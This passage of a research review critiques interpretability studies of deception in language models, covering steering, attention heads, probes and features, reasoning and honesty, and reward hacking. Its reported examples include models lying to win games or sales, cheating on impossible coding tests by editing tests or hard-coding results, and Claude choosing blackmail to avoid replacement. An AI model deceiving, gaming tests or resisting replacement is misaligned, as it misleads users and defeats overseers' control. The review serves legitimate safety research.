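Testing only the highest steering strength would underestimate the effect, because text that makes little sense is hard to rate as deceptive. Counting every wrong answer as a lie, as Nyoma did at first, overestimates it. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steered Llama models gave accurate answers 70–90% of the time when their responses were fully coherent and 30–35% of the time when they were barely coherent. The extra errors come from damage, not lying. Steering with random directions, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* did, shows how much change any disturbance would cause.

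Steering can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. A model that lies less after steering might, for example, have become more cautious in general or worse at following instructions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures such changes by steering one behavior at increasing strength and recording how quickly each of 67 behaviors changes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) examines eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma models and finds that no steering method had a better overall trade-off between effect and side effects than asking for the behavior in the prompt.

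*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering may be unreliable because a direction can carry several concepts at once, or because a large push can move activations outside the range the model normally produces. The effects of steering also depend on how researchers compute the direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares two methods for making Llama-3.1-8B invent fewer facts. One method also made the model contradict supplied texts less often, while the other made it do so more often.

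Huan and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they computed a direction from malicious lies to white lies. They told a model to lie maliciously to a user who had baked a bad cake. When they steered it toward white lies, the model called the cake "divine", which is still a lie but a kind one. The direction may only represent the difference between cruelty and kindness.

### Twelve attention heads

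In their main experiment, Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to give a one-word lie about the capital of Australia, then traced where the model forms that lie. A chat model's input contains a few "template tokens" between the question and the answer, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens are the same for every question.

At the question mark, the model's intermediate vectors pointed clearly to "Canberra". Two tokens later, within the template, the leading candidates were New York, Sydney and Perth, and at the last template token the model settled on Melbourne. The lie was therefore partly formed before the answer began, though the model also starts forming true answers early.

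To find out whether the template tokens matter, Huan and colleagues set parts of the model's computation at those tokens to zero, five layers at a time, for 200 prompts. Zeroing the small networks in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth despite the instruction to lie, but made little difference when the model was answering truthfully anyway. Their rating scale gave a convincing lie 9 points, gibberish 3 and the truth 0, so damaged output could have been mistaken for partial honesty. They therefore checked separately that the model had gone back to true answers.

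They also blocked the flow of information between tokens and found that the template tokens take in the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token, which produces the answer, collects the result at around layer 13.

This flow runs through attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 of them, so Huan and colleagues selected heads one at a time, starting with the head whose removal reduced lying most, then adding the one whose removal reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10% of the time and answered falsely more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Removing 12 heads reduced instructed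 lying to about the model's ordinary error rate.

That is a striking result for about 1% of the heads, but some of them may only pass on the instruction to lie. A person who doesn't hear the words "tell a lie" will also answer "Canberra". A good control would be an instruction that changes the answer without making it false, such as asking for Australia's largest city instead of its capital. If the model without the 12 heads ignored that instruction too, the heads would be for following instructions rather than for lying.

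The experiment supports part of the first prediction, that a lying model represents its statement as false. The model's activations contain the true answer before it lies, and the true answer returns when the heads are removed. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the truth to choose its lie. To test this, researchers could change the activations to make the model treat Sydney as Australia's capital. A liar has to avoid the true answer, so if the model uses the truth, it should stop offering Sydney as a lie and might even offer Canberra.

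There is little evidence that the heads matter beyond one-word answers. Huan and colleagues give one example of a longer answer, in which they removed 20 heads. When asked for an untrue account of Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, while the altered model described the founder of Amazon.

In their salesperson dialogues, they used steering instead of removing heads. In layers 10 to 15, they applied the direction they had derived from orders to lie or tell the truth. When the model was ordered to lie in response to direct questions, this raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 61.3% to 59.7%.

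The dialogues are closer to the human experiments because the seller gains from dishonesty and isn't directly told to lie. The model plays a seller who knows a product's strengths and faults. Over three rounds, a buyer who has heard a rumor about one fault asks about it. One judge model rates the seller's honesty against the facts, and another gives a sales score for how well the product comes across. Huan and colleagues gave the seller 20 personalities, from one who will do anything to make a sale to one who values long-term customers. Steering the model toward honesty generally made the seller more honest and lowered its sales scores, but steered sellers tended to get better sales scores than equally honest unsteered sellers.

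In one dialogue, the product is a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users. The unsteered seller began by telling a customer with sensitive skin that only a tiny fraction of cyclists had any problems. The steered seller warned of severe reactions immediately, and was rated 7 out of 10 for honesty, compared with 4 for the unsteered seller. Neither seller mentioned that the fastener fails more than 30% of the time. So a direction learned from explicit orders to lie can also affect lies told to make a sale. Nobody yet knows whether the 12 heads are involved in those lies.

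### Which parts of a probe affect the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* breaks a truth probe into components to see which ones affect what the model says. When Gemma-2-9B is instructed to judge statements falsely, the probe still separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

If dᵢ is the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature and fᵢ is its activity, the probe's score, leaving out its constant, splits into one term for each feature:

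w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + f₃(w·d₃) + …

The researchers ranked the features by w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. They made a second ranking by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 200 features on the two lists had only 22 in common. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

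| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

All the answers were still a valid "True" or "False", so damage to the model doesn't explain the changes. The features most closely aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the features high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores activity. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing if its activity is zero, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 10 contributes 2. The third set accounts for activity and changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%. The probe's direction therefore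 affects behavior, though many features aligned with it contribute little.

We can learn less about lying from this experiment. A model that always followed the instruction to answer falsely would never be right, but this one was right about 40% of the time. It called 710 of a sample of 800 statements true, which looks more like a habit of saying "True" than consistent lying. Removing 16 features from both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell to 33%. The features seem to push the model toward saying "True", so removing them did not make it more honest.

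A sparse autoencoder can also lose the information a probe uses. The researchers tried their method on another probe, which detects code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding the expected results. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal, and removing features hardly changed the probe's output on the original activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), by contrast, features from Gemma-2-27B kept most of the information about deception, although they were no better than the raw activations for detecting it. Researchers have to check for this loss each time before they draw conclusions from changing features.

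### Exploitation and lying in Llama-3.3-70B

Berg and Lulla used steering to study the Dark Triad of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They amplified three features in Llama-3.3-70B, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences", and gave the model personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, 12 everyday scenarios and six sender–receiver games adapted from Gneezy's classic test of human dishonesty.

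Steering made the model more antisocial. Its average score on the scenarios, where 1 is the most decent choice and 5 the least, rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4. On an empathy questionnaire, its callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its ability to recognize other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. People with strong Dark Triad traits show a similar combination.

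Steering did not change the measures of deception. In one scenario, the model could let a colleague take the blame for something, and in another it could hide a defect from a car buyer. It scored 1 on both with and without steering. Its answers in the six sender–receiver games also stayed the same. Berg and Lulla infer that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes, possibly because developers have trained models especially hard against deception. If the processes are separate, that would count against the prediction that one process serves several forms of dishonesty.

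The sender–receiver results can't support that inference, because the task doesn't seem to have measured lying for gain. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of options A and B, the model still recommended B, even if that meant its recommendation changed from a lie to the truth. Their check on message order rules out a habit of picking one position, so the model seems to have recommended B by default, whoever stood to gain. When they let it write an explanation, it sometimes wrote that an outcome was better for it even though both options paid it the same.

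Berg and Lulla also told an unsteered model that it was deeply Machiavellian and manipulated others for personal gain. Its average on the everyday scenarios jumped to 4.83, but its six sender–receiver answers stayed the same. If that instruction can't change the answers, we can't learn anything from steering's failure to change them.

The two scenarios are better evidence, though still weak. Both scores were already at the minimum, so steering could only have raised them. We know they can rise because the 12 items averaged 4.83 under the Machiavellian prompt, for a total of 58 out of 60. If both scores had stayed at 1, the total could have been at most 52. But a small effect of steering could easily go unnoticed. If steering raised the chance of a score above 1 from 0.1% to 5%, five trials would all still score 1 about three-quarters of the time. The model's probabilities for each possible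 score would reveal such a change.

Five trials also make the main effect look larger than it is. The model clearly changed, but the rise was only 0.77 points on a five-point scale. Berg and Lulla divide this rise by a standard deviation of about 0.07 and report an effect size of d = 10.62, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. In studies of people, the standard deviation reflects differences between individuals, but here it reflects differences between five nearly identical runs of one model on the same 12 items.

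Whether steering affected deception also depends on which items count as deception. The model became much more willing to let a misunderstanding continue that benefited it (from 2 to 3.6) and to take credit for a team's work (from 2 to 4). Berg and Lulla class the first as exploitation and the second as grandiosity, but both can leave someone with a false belief. In one moral dilemma, steering also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

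The results on moral dilemmas also cast doubt on the steering. The model normally endorsed 20% of the harmful acts that would bring little benefit. This rose to 48% when Berg and Lulla turned the features up, but also to 40% when they turned them down. If the features only controlled how antisocial the model was, turning them down should not have doubled the figure. Some of the change may come from disturbing the model, whichever way the features are turned. This experiment doesn't show that exploitation and deception are separate in Llama-3.3-70B, though they may well be.

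### A lie that can vary in size

A better test would let the model lie by more or less, and would vary what it gains. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models a game of this kind, based on work that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. An advisor sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses a number a. Their payoffs are

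receiver: −(a − ω)²  advisor: −(a − ω − b)².

The receiver does best by choosing ω exactly, while the advisor wants the receiver to choose ω + b. Suppose ω is 0.40, b is 0.12 and the receiver trusts the advisor completely, choosing whatever number the advisor sends. If the advisor honestly sends 0.40, the advisor gets −(0.40 − 0.52)² = −0.0144 and the receiver gets 0. If the advisor sends 0.52, the advisor gets 0 and the receiver gets −0.0144. If the advisor sends 0.46, each gets −0.0036, so halving the size of the lie still gives the advisor three-quarters of the possible gain and does a quarter of the harm to the receiver.

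Researchers could run this game at several values of b and measure how much the model's exaggeration grows with b. If it exaggerated by 0.06 when b was 0.12 and by 0.02 when b was 0.04, the slope would be 0.5. Steering that affects lying for gain should change the slope. If steering made the model exploitative in other tasks but left the slope unchanged, that would be evidence that exploitation and lying for gain involve separate processes. Some trials should use a negative b, so that a habit of giving high numbers isn't mistaken for lying. A default of this kind spoiled the sender–receiver task.

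The unsteered models generally stated a number close to ω + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their messages were within 0.002 of it. These messages could be lies told for the maximum gain, but the models sent much the same ones when the prompt stressed honesty, so they may have been naming the choice they wanted the receiver to make rather than making a claim about ω. To remove this ambiguity, the test would also need a prompt that requires a statement of the form "the number I saw was …".

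The receiver also has to trust the model's messages, and the model has to know that it does. Hasani Balyani and colleagues evaluated the messages with a receiver that had learned how each model's messages related to ω. That receiver could subtract the 0.12 and choose 0.40, which left the advisor no better off than if it had been honest. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Berg and Lulla steered, would be a poor choice for the test because it broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages and passed only 7% of the checks on whether it understood what each player wanted. It may have understood the payoffs in Berg and Lulla's experiment just as poorly.

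### When a feature's label is wrong

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for features that become active when a model lies to win a game. In their version of the party game Secret Hitler, the model is secretly the leader of the Fascists and wins if the other players elect it president. It receives a made-up transcript of the first five rounds and the start of the sixth, in which two players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some played only a couple of times. The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lying wasn't entirely spontaneous.

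In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, about secrecy, was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues then tuned more than 100 features in Llama-3.3-70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of the political parties. The leader of the slugs kept claiming to be a snail, even when the researchers turned features such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up. The same tool worked on simpler subjects. For example, turning down features about bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

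The difference between bananas and lies suggests that the labels fail because they describe the texts on which a feature is active. Texts about deception, such as news reports about fraud and novels about betrayal, are mostly written by people who aren't deceiving anyone. A feature that responds to this subject is correctly labelled, but we shouldn't expect it to respond to "I am a Snail", which doesn't mention deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's deception feature, which was more active for crewmates than for impostors, probably had the same problem.

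Even a correctly labeled feature might not control the lie. The model may rely on many features at once, such as those for its role, its goal and persuasive speech, so tuning one changes little. DeLeeuw and colleagues sometimes stopped the lying by suppressing three features together, but the model's answers then became badly incoherent. They acknowledge that features that matter for lying may also matter for playing the game at all, in which case some of the incoherent answers could hide a real effect. Turning up a single feature, labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations", did make the model confess in the style of a public apology, although nothing in the label suggests honesty.

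Researchers can choose features by what the model does instead of by their labels, as Berg and Lulla did, but the comparison then has to isolate lying. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues compared runs in which a Llama model made an insider trade with runs in which it refused. The unlabeled features separated the two groups fairly well, but the labels later looked up for the most distinctive ones concerned securities regulation, trading and quantities in data tables. Such features could distinguish a trade from a refusal without containing any information about deception. Comparing false and true statements by the same player, in the same role and at the same point in the game, would be more likely to find features that affect lying, and steering could then test whether they do.

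## Deliberation and honesty when honesty has a cost

If models lie the way people do, time to think should change their honesty as it changes people's. This is easy to test because a language model can deliberate in writing before it answers, and researchers can stop it after any sentence, ask for its answer and record its activations. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Think Before You Lie* (2026) and found that reasoning made models more honest.

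### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

The researchers wrote a set of dilemmas in which honesty has a cost, and they added similar costs to an existing set. In one of the new dilemmas, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis. The model has to recommend either correcting the manager or silently accepting the praise. Correcting the manager costs the narrator a raise, which the researchers set at six amounts from $1,000 to $100,000. In one of the existing dilemmas, a competitive gamer finds a bug that would guarantee victory in a match with prize money.

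The researchers label the options A and B in random order. They measure the model's immediate answer by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token right after the question. To measure its answer after deliberation, they have it write 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or reasoning of any length, and then read the same probabilities.

The tests covered six open models: three sizes of Gemma 3, two of Qwen 3, and Olmo 3 7B. When the models answered immediately, they favored the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the cost of honesty rose. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, also became more honest with reasoning, but setting its reasoning level to low, medium or high made almost no difference.

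Part of the effect comes from the order of the options. The models tended to choose whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this bias, so it increased honesty most when the deceptive option came last. Reasoning usually increased honesty in the other order too.

### Whether the arguments do the work

Yuan and colleagues doubt that a model becomes more honest because it finds good arguments for honesty as it writes. They took reasoning texts from the largest Gemma model, half leading to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones, and cut each text just before it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash then correctly predicted about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, even though the shortened texts averaged almost 1,000 words.

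Many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons. In one, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, who find the wrapper. The babysitter can admit that the child ate the sandwich or claim to have eaten it. The model listed the advantages and drawbacks of each option, then recommended the lie, mainly to protect the child.

Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive texts and only 3% of the honest ones. Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as chance, but a reader who learned nothing from the texts would predict deception equally often for both kinds. With 100 texts of each kind, 53 of Gemini's 56 predictions of deception would be correct, or 95%. The texts therefore contain a lot of information about the decision, and Gemini seems to guess "honest" when the evidence is unclear. In a looser test, which kept the first 1,000 words even if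 they revealed the decision, Gemini recognized 70% to 81% of the deceptive texts from three models.

Other findings give better reasons to doubt that the arguments matter. Telling a model to reason often switched its answer to the honest one before it had written a word. Reasoning also rarely helped different models on the same dilemmas. Among dilemmas where it turned a deceptive answer honest in at least one of two models, it did so in both only 17% of the time on average. A convincing argument should work on more than one model. However, reasoning can only correct a model that started with the deceptive answer, and different models may have started with it on different dilemmas, which could partly explain the low overlap.

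### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of activation space than honest ones. As the model writes a long text, it moves through this space and leaves a deceptive region more easily than an honest one. They compare deception to a metastable state, which a small disturbance can tip into a more stable one.

To test this, they reworded the dilemmas, had the models reason about the same dilemma five times, and added a small amount of random noise to the models' activations during writing. In all three tests, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

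When a model reasons through the same dilemma repeatedly, its deceptive answers change more often than its honest ones because honest answers are more common. Suppose a model answers each dilemma twice and 80% of its answers are honest. An honest answer followed by a deceptive one must be as common as the opposite order, because nothing distinguishes the first attempt from the second. If each order makes up 10% of all pairs, then 10/80 = 12.5% of honest answers change and 10/20 = 50% of deceptive ones do. Deceptive answers must change four times as often, whatever regions they occupy. The same argument applies to rewording, as long as the original wording is as likely to get an honest answer as the new one.

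Noise, a different kind of disturbance, had no clear effect when the models answered immediately, except in one model on one set of dilemmas. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise has to build up over many tokens to have an effect. However, noise during a long text also changes what the model writes, so the greater frequency of honest answers could explain this result too.

Yuan and colleagues also asked the model for an answer after every sentence of reasoning and measured how long it kept the same answer. They used texts in which the final answer differed from the immediate one, half ending in honesty and half in deception. In the smallest Gemma model, runs of honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones, even in texts that ended in deception. Balancing the endings makes this better evidence than the disturbance tests, but a general tendency toward honesty would still produce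 longer honest runs.

The most direct test of the regions uses pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same kind of choice and the same letter. The researchers took the last layer's vectors just before the letter, h₀ and h₁, and moved from one to the other along an arc:

h(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) h₀ + sin(tθ) h₁] / sin θ.

Here θ is the angle between the vectors, and t goes from 0 to 1. A path "survives" if the letter's probability stays above 0.5 throughout. The table gives the share of paths that survived, with and without added noise.

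| Model | Honest, no noise | Deceptive, no noise | Honest, noise | Deceptive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the deceptive regions have holes or consist of separate islands, but this is unlikely to explain the failures that occurred without noise. A model turns its last layer's vector into token scores by taking weighted sums, so each token's score along the path is a blend of its scores at the two ends, with positive weights that add up to at least 1. If "A" leads "B" by 4 points at one end and 1 point at the other, it leads by at least 2.5 halfway between. More generally, a letter with over half the probability at both ends keeps over half all along the path.

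A failed path therefore suggests that the letter had less than half the probability at one end, unless the blended vectors went through further processing. The average probability on Olmo's deceptive paths was only 0.66, which also suggests that the model was unsure of its answers. Deceptive answers may be easier to overturn simply because the models are less sure of them.

### What a non-moral control would show

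Suppose a model recommends tea over coffee 80% of the time. Researchers could reword the question, repeat it and add noise to see whether "coffee" changes as easily as a deceptive answer does. They could also check whether reasoning moves the model toward tea. If both were true, the deception results would reflect how uncommon answers behave in general, not something specific to deception. For a fair comparison, the model would have to choose coffee as often, and with as much confidence, as it chooses to deceive.

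Yuan and colleagues' control questions don't provide this comparison. In one kind, the model chooses between equally good jams that cost $5 and $20. This checks that it can compare costs, but the answer is too obvious to produce many minority choices. In another, the model must say whether New York City is in the United States, and is told that a hospital's power will be cut if it says yes. Because the false answer prevents harm, this kind could show whether models return to the truth or to whatever seems morally right. Yuan and colleagues don't report stability separately for either kind.

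Honesty training could also explain the stability. All the models had gone through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in which developers usually reward honesty. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training may be what makes deceptive answers fragile. Running the same tests on versions of the models from before this training would help test this explanation. A trained habit of honesty could still resemble a human one, though. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, suggest that people may be intuitively honest because behavior that usually benefits them becomes a habit.

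### Whether people do the opposite

Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they say tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. The human evidence is more mixed. Capraro and colleagues found that people were more honest under time pressure, but the effect was clear in only one of their two versions of the task. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no effect among 764 people reporting die rolls.

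The tasks also differ. Capraro and colleagues' participants earned an extra five cents by lying, at another participant's expense. The models are unpaid and recommend what someone else should do. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation may not show what a model would do under stress. People, too, might advise a friend to own up but keep quiet in the same situation. A closer comparison would give people the same unpaid dilemmas, with some answering quickly and others writing out their reasons first. Writing out reasons might make people more honest too.

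These models were honest most of the time and became more honest when they deliberated. This is weak evidence against the fourth prediction, that deliberation would make a habitually honest model less honest. That prediction was mainly about lies with no particular victim, but in the stolen-credit dilemma the teammate is a victim.

When models act for themselves, their reasoning doesn't always lead to honesty. *Trilemma* (2026) gives AI agents work in which honesty can conflict with keeping a secret or finishing the task. In one case, an agent acknowledges in its reasoning that a statement is false, then concludes "it's not a lie". In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models make public promises in games and often break them for gain, and most models' reasoning shows no sign that they recognize they are breaking a promise.

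### Deception directions in a reasoning model

A model can also give a false answer after writing the truth in its reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied this in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, using QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They gave the model a factual statement and told it that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. A user then asked a yes-or-no question about the fact. The model lied at least 60% of the time in each of six subject areas.

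To find a direction for deception, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt for 400 statements, with and without the threat, and took the main axis along which the two sets of activations differed. A classifier based on this direction was 89% accurate. However, the direction may represent the threat rather than deception, because it captures what the threat changes before the model has written any reasoning. The test combined threatening prompts with prompts that merely allowed the model to lie, and the model never lied after the second kind. If the test had equal numbers of each, a classifier that only recognized the threat would be right on every prompt without a threat and on every threatening prompt that produced a lie. It would reach 89% accuracy if 78% of the threatening prompts produced lies.

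Steering gives better evidence. When Wang and colleagues added the direction at layers 39 to 55, without any threat in the prompt, the share of lies rose from 0% to 40%, and 8% of responses broke the task's rules. In one example, the prompt stated that Nestlé is not headquartered in Mexico. The steered model wrote that Nestlé is headquartered in Switzerland, concluded that the user wanted it to lie, and answered that the headquarters are in Mexico. This fits the prediction that a lying model represents its statement as false, since the model wrote the truth before contradicting it.

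In other cases, the steered model reached the honest answer in its reasoning but still gave the false one. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering can make the written reasoning an unreliable guide to the answer. But if they were still steering when the model answered, they may have changed the answer directly. Turning the steering off after the reasoning would show whether the lie had formed earlier.

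They also had the model play characters with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband. Another model rated its answers for deception on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering toward honesty lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.59, and steering away from it raised the average to 0.83. Instructing the model to be honest worked slightly better than steering, lowering the average to 0.53.

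### Finding the sentence that fixes the choice

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the point in a model's reasoning where deception becomes likely. They used five games:

- a card player announces the rank of cards laid face down;
- a guide who earns money for each instruction leads someone through a maze;
- a financial adviser earns the highest commission on the worst product;
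- a used-car seller answers questions about a car with hidden defects;
- a job candidate can invent a better offer from another employer.

No prompt asks for deception. The researchers know the full state of each game, so they can label a response deceptive without judging the model's intent. But in the maze, this means any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is a mistake.

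For each reasoning text, they kept the first k sentences, had the model complete the text 50 times, and calculated p(k), the share of completions that ended in deception. They say that a sentence commits the model to deception if

p(k) − p(k − 1) > 0.3.

If 10 of 50 completions are deceptive after sentence 20 and 30 of 50 after sentence 21, the deceptive share rises by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so sentence 21 qualifies. The standard error of each share is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or about 0.1 for the difference, so a jump of 0.3 is unlikely to be chance in any one comparison. The same rule was used in reverse to find commitments to honesty.

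| Model | Deceptive texts with a commitment sentence | Its average position | Honest texts with a commitment sentence | Its average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58% of the way through | 34.1% | 67% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 67% | 21.2% | 67% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 66% | 36.5% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57% | 71.0% | 53% |

In three of the four models, most deceptive texts have no commitment sentence. Deception must have become likely more gradually in those texts, or been likely from the start. When there is a commitment sentence, it usually comes somewhat past the middle of the text.

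People could often recognize the decision in commitment sentences. When the text stopped just before the commitment sentence, a majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the outcome unclear in the rest. When the text included the sentence, a majority predicted deception in 78.7% of cases. This may help explain why Gemini missed so many deceptive decisions in Yuan and colleagues' test, where the texts stopped just before the decision.

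A model may commit itself by writing a commitment sentence, so the sentence doesn't necessarily reveal a plan the model already had. Models choose each token partly at random, and Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a difference between runs that first arises in this random choice is no evidence of an earlier hidden commitment. Suppose a model is told to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE". If its internal state is identical in every run until someone asks for the number, and it then gives different numbers, it can't have picked one in advance.

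Readings of activations suggest that the point at which a model decides depends on the task. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, where agents faced broken tools or missing files, a detector's AUROC for eventual deception rose from 0.51 after the first step to 0.80 after ten. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns a different decision, for the first three-quarters of the reasoning a probe did little better than a prediction from the text alone, but its AUROC reached 0.976 at the end. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. Late readings can mislead, because a probe may be detecting the next word instead of the decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that, in several settings, probes applied just before a model named a possible answer predicted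 that name much better than they predicted the final answer.

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether commitment looks the same inside the model across games. They trained classifiers to recognize deceptive commitment sentences in four games and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the wording did little or no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.54. Those that used activations reached 0.65 to 0.71, and those that used attention patterns 0.64 to 0.73.

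They then looked for attention heads that affect the commitment. At the commitment sentence, they replaced the output of selected heads with output from an honest continuation of the same text, and measured the drop in the deceptive sentence's probability. Using only the card game, they found sets of 8 to 128 heads, depending on the model, for which this replacement at least halved the probability in the examples used to choose them. In the other four games, replacing the output of the same heads reduced the probability by 31% to 77%, while replacing that of random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%. Steering the selected heads briefly in the smallest model lowered the share of deceptive completions from 63.0% to 51.9%.

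This is some of the better evidence that one process serves several forms of dishonesty, since bluffing at cards and hiding a car's defects have little wording in common. But these heads, like the 12 in Huan and colleagues' experiment, may not be specific to deception. Merrill and Srivastava suggest studying whether commitments to other things, such as wrong solutions, share the same mechanisms. A simple first step would be to replace the heads' output when a model is choosing between two honest moves.

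## Internal states that precede cheating after repeated failure

People are more likely to cheat after missing a goal, and language models often cheat at coding tasks they can't solve. A model working as a coding agent writes a program, tests it, reads the results and tries again, sometimes for more than a hundred turns. Researchers can record its activations throughout and check whether some internal state builds up before it cheats.

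### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

The cheating in these studies is reward hacking, which means passing a task's tests without doing the task. An agent might delete a failing test or write a program that prints the expected answers without calculating them. For ImpossibleBench (2025), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues changed the tests of ordinary coding problems so that an agent could pass them only by cheating. A test may require the same code to produce two different outputs for the same input. The instructions forbid editing the tests, so the right response is to report that the task is impossible.

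Researchers can score this kind of cheating without knowing what the model believes. Passing the tests requires cheating, and the log of the agent's actions shows when it edited them. With claims about a private die roll, by contrast, nobody can tell which ones are false.

The two tasks also measure different things. Cheating on a die roll requires lying about the result, and it doesn't follow a failed attempt. A coding agent can break a rule without lying if it edits a test and tells the user. It may also treat the edit as justified. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B gave reasons for its edits, such as a typo in the test.

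They also used programming problems that do have honest solutions. They told the model to solve these itself but gave it access to a function called zzz that returns the answer, so any submission that calls zzz counts as cheating. In another of their tests, CheatBench, an agent writes a document for a client and a reviewer keeps rejecting it. Copying a competitor's version counts as cheating, but this scoring is less certain because the instructions don't clearly forbid copying.

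### The "desperate" vector in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) about a character who feels that emotion. To get the vector for "desperate," they averaged the model's activations over the stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average over the stories for all the emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, since these could distort the readings.

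The researchers can use each vector as a probe and read it at every token. To check that the readings depend on more than emotional words, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. The readings mostly reflect emotion in the words the model is processing or about to write, whether that emotion belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant the model plays. A high reading therefore doesn't mean that the model is in a lasting mood.

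The team then gave Claude coding tasks with requirements that it couldn't meet honestly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a task in which Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, which wouldn't work for other lists. The reading spiked when Claude considered cheating this way and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

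Across a set of such tasks, steering toward "desperate" made cheating more common and steering toward "calm" made it less common. The same vectors also affected blackmail. In a test where Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and knows a secret about the executive responsible for replacing it, an early version of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering toward desperation and away from calm raised this rate to 72%, while steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%. This shared effect on coding shortcuts and blackmail gives some support to the prediction that one process serves several forms of dishonesty, though neither act has to involve a lie.

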